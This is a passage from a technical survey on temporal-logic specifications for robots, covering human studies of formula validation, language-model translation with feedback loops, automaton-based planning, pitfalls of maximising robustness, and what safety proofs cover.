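Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this by making people draw example runs. Their 55 participants each judged ten rules for a similar game, now choosing only between sound and faulty. Two of the groups had to draw three winning runs that obeyed a rule before calling it sound, or a losing run that obeyed it before calling it faulty. For one of these groups, a program rejected any run that broke the rule.

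| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| no drawing | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| drawing | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| drawing, with a program checking the runs | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, although drawing nearly doubled the time. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Guessing would score 50% here, so the results don't show that people did better than in the earlier study.

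The drawings help explain why the exercise achieved so little. When a rule was faulty, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it. A rule can allow three winning runs and also allow a losing one. One participant used a better strategy, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could search for such runs, for example those that satisfy the rule by the smallest margin. In the robot example, the run to show would be (∅, g, s). Roy and Huang's learner finds runs like this by comparing rival formulas.

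Another option is to draw the formula as a timeline. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends ltl2timeline, a tool that does this for LTL formulas, so that developers without training can check a formula written by a language model. English text and trees did not improve accuracy in Siu and colleagues' study, so timelines need the same kind of test before anyone relies on them.

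### Explaining the formula and revising it

In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), the person does not see the formula. A language model translates their request into STL, and a separate step describes the formula in words without access to the request. The person accepts the description or writes a correction, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, a projector blind had to stay closed for the next five minutes. The model generated F_[0,300] closed, with the description that the blind would be closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. One correction changed the F to a G.

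Ye and Yin tested the loop on 500 requirements written by experts, with language models playing the user. With the best translators, about 89% of formulas were correct at the first attempt, and the loop ended with an accepted formula for 99.2% of the requirements. Experts checked 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct. Replacing the corrections with "that is wrong, try again" lowered accuracy by 10 to 27 points, which shows that their content mattered.

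The study also included 280 sessions with real users, pairing 40 requirements with each of seven translators. The users accepted a formula in 202 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest translators. The study doesn't show how often people accepted a wrong formula, because the expert audit covered only formulas that language models had accepted.

Another experiment shows why this matters. Ye and Yin made the simulated user wrongly accept 10% of the time.

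| Translator | Correct with the normal user | Correct with the careless user | Accepted with the careless user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.0% | 37.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 62.5% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 99.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% |

Over repeated rounds, users become more likely to accept a formula, but accuracy falls. A user with a 10% chance of accepting any wrong formula has a 65% chance of accepting one within ten rounds of wrong formulas. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study missed over half of the rules that allowed a loss, though comparing a description with one's own request is probably easier than thinking through a game.

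A designer can also miss the problem when the description is accurate. "Stay out of the spill until you reach the goal" is exactly what ¬s U g means, but it allows entering the spill after reaching the goal, and a designer who hasn't thought about the way back will accept it.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) withholds formulas that look unreliable. For one of its signals, a language model describes the formula in words and another scores how well the description matches the request. On STL, given one right and one wrong formula, this score marks the wrong one as more suspicious only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Ye and Yin's check agreed with experts on 398 of 400 cases. They build the description from the formula's syntax tree, which may explain part of the difference, but the two tests used different formulas.

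Wang and colleagues combine this signal with a second one, how much repeated translations of the same request disagree. They choose the cutoff using n translations already known to be right or wrong, so that

(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, at most four wrong formulas may pass. If future requests resemble these 99, the chance that a request leads to an accepted wrong formula is then at most 5% on average. The 5% is a share of all requests, so if the program accepts only a quarter of them, up to one in five accepted formulas could be wrong.

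### Following a formula with an automaton

After a designer approves a formula, a program can compile it into an automaton, and the robot can choose its actions based on the automaton's state. Three states are enough for F g ∧ G ¬s.

| State | After ∅ | After g | After s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: not yet at the goal, no spill | A | B | C |
| B: has reached the goal, no spill | B | B | C |
| C: has touched the spill | C | C | C |

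A run succeeds if it ends in B. On a grid with 100 cells, the planner works with 300 combinations of cell and state, and it can use ordinary methods for decision processes. For ¬s U g, only one entry changes, so that a spill in state B leaves the automaton in B. The planner will then treat the spill as ordinary floor on the way back.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes two drawbacks of this approach. The automaton can be far larger than the formula, growing double-exponentially in the worst case. The reward also depends only on whether the whole run succeeds, so a robot that starts with random behaviour may rarely receive it. The usual remedy is to add smaller rewards for progress through the automaton.

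One method replaces the automaton with a neural network that predicts, from the run so far, whether the run will satisfy the formula. A second network chooses the actions, using the first network's internal features as its memory. Suppose each prediction is within 0.05 of the true probability of success, and from any given position, the success probabilities of any two automaton states differ by more than 0.2. Then the predictions for two histories ending at the same position differ by at most 0.1 if the automaton state is the same and by more than 0.1 if it is different, so the network's output distinguishes the states. The 0.2 gap may not exist early in training, because a robot that almost always fails has a success probability near zero in every state.

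The proof also assumes that a run succeeds as soon as it reaches an accepting state. That rule would count (∅, g, s) in the table above as a success, because the run reaches B before the spill. The theorem therefore does not cover the robot's objective unless the automaton also receives a signal that the run has ended. Brozovich and colleagues report that their method did better than automaton-based methods on navigation with a simulated four-legged robot. The formulas in these tasks were given, so the result concerns how well a robot can follow a formula, whatever its source.

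### Maximising robustness

For signals, a planner can search for the run with the highest robustness, or a learning system can receive the robustness as a reward at the end of each run. Either way, the robustness of an "and" reflects only its worst margin. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* gives the example of a rule that a robot stay at least 2,000 millimetres from a wall and the temperature stay at least 18 degrees. It notes that a robustness of −20 can mean that the robot is 20 millimetres too close or that the room is 20 degrees too cold. If the robot is 20 millimetres too close and the room is 10 degrees too cold, warming the room alone does not raise the robustness.

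The same problem arises when all the margins use the same unit. The table shows scores for three runs under a three-clause rule. The smooth minimum is −(1/k) ln(e^(−kr₁) + e^(−kr₂) + e^(−kr₃)), where r₁ to r₃ are the margins and k = 10.

| Run | Margins | Robustness (minimum) | Average | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breaks one clause | −0.5, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| breaks all three | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.51 |
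| keeps all three | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Robustness ranks the run that breaks all three clauses higher than the run that breaks only one. The average corrects this, but it gives its highest score to a run that breaks the rule. The smooth minimum also ranks the run that breaks one clause higher than the run that breaks all three, but it gives the rule-keeping run a slightly negative score. Raising k to 100 increases that score to 0.09, but it also moves the run that breaks all three clauses back to second place.

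The smooth minimum is never higher than the true minimum, so a positive score still means that every clause holds. The smooth maximum, used for "eventually", is never lower than the true maximum, so it can be positive when the robot never reaches its target. If the robot misses by 0.05 at each of two moments, the smooth maximum with k = 10 is about 0.02, which wrongly indicates that it arrived.

Maximising the minimum can also lead to needlessly large margins. Suppose the robot's start and goal are 6 metres apart, with a round spill of radius 1 metre halfway between them. The rule still requires the robot to come within 0.5 metres of the goal and stay at least 0.2 metres from the spill. The table gives the shortest route for three clearances, assuming the robot has enough time and stops at the centre of the goal.

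| Closest approach to the spill | Length of route | Robustness, goal radius 0.5 m | Robustness, goal radius 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 6.57 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 m | 6.99 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.7 m | 8.66 m | 0.5 | 1.5 |

All three routes satisfy the rule. With the smaller goal, robustness stops rising at a clearance of 0.7 metres, because the goal margin can't exceed 0.5. The 6.99-metre and 8.66-metre routes both score 0.5, so maximising robustness doesn't favour the shorter one. Enlarging the goal makes the task easier, but a planner that maximises robustness then takes the longest route, which is two metres longer than necessary.

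A designer can avoid this by using robustness as a constraint. If the planner has to find the shortest route with a robustness of at least 0.1, it chooses the 6.57-metre route with either goal. The designer then has to decide how much robustness to require.

### When a learned formula controls the robot

A formula's accuracy on labeled signals is a poor guide to the behaviour it will produce as an objective. Li and colleagues' formula for the two-block task omits block B and requires block A to stay inside a box 34.88 units wide and 25.09 deep. A robot can therefore reach the highest possible robustness, about 12.5, by holding block A near the middle of the box.

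Few of the experiments compare a robot's final behaviour with the intended task. Puranic and colleagues made this comparison for their simulated factory robot, which performed almost as well with the learned reward as with an expert's, but users had written the formulas themselves.

There is also little evidence that people understand the results. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Hurley and colleagues similarly criticise six papers on policy learning for showing that a program can learn a policy without testing whether people can interpret it. The six include papers by Camacho and McIlraith and by Chou and colleagues, and the 2024 paper *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

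### What a safety guarantee covers

A planner can prove that every run it allows satisfies a formula. The proof applies to the formula as written, so a robot proved to satisfy ¬s U g may drive through the spill after reaching the goal. It also applies to the measurements and propositions as the sensors report them. Suppose the robot follows the 6.57-metre route with a distance sensor that reads 0.15 metres too high. The recorded clearance is 0.3 metres and the robustness is 0.1, but the real clearance is 0.15 metres, which breaks the rule.

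On the 6.99-metre route, the same error would leave a real clearance of 0.55 metres, so extra margin can be worthwhile when sensors are unreliable. Extra margin doesn't help if the camera misses the spill, because the proposition s is then false throughout the trace, the automaton ends in state B, and the run counts as a success. The sign guarantee for weighted formulas has the same limit, since these formulas rank signals as recorded.
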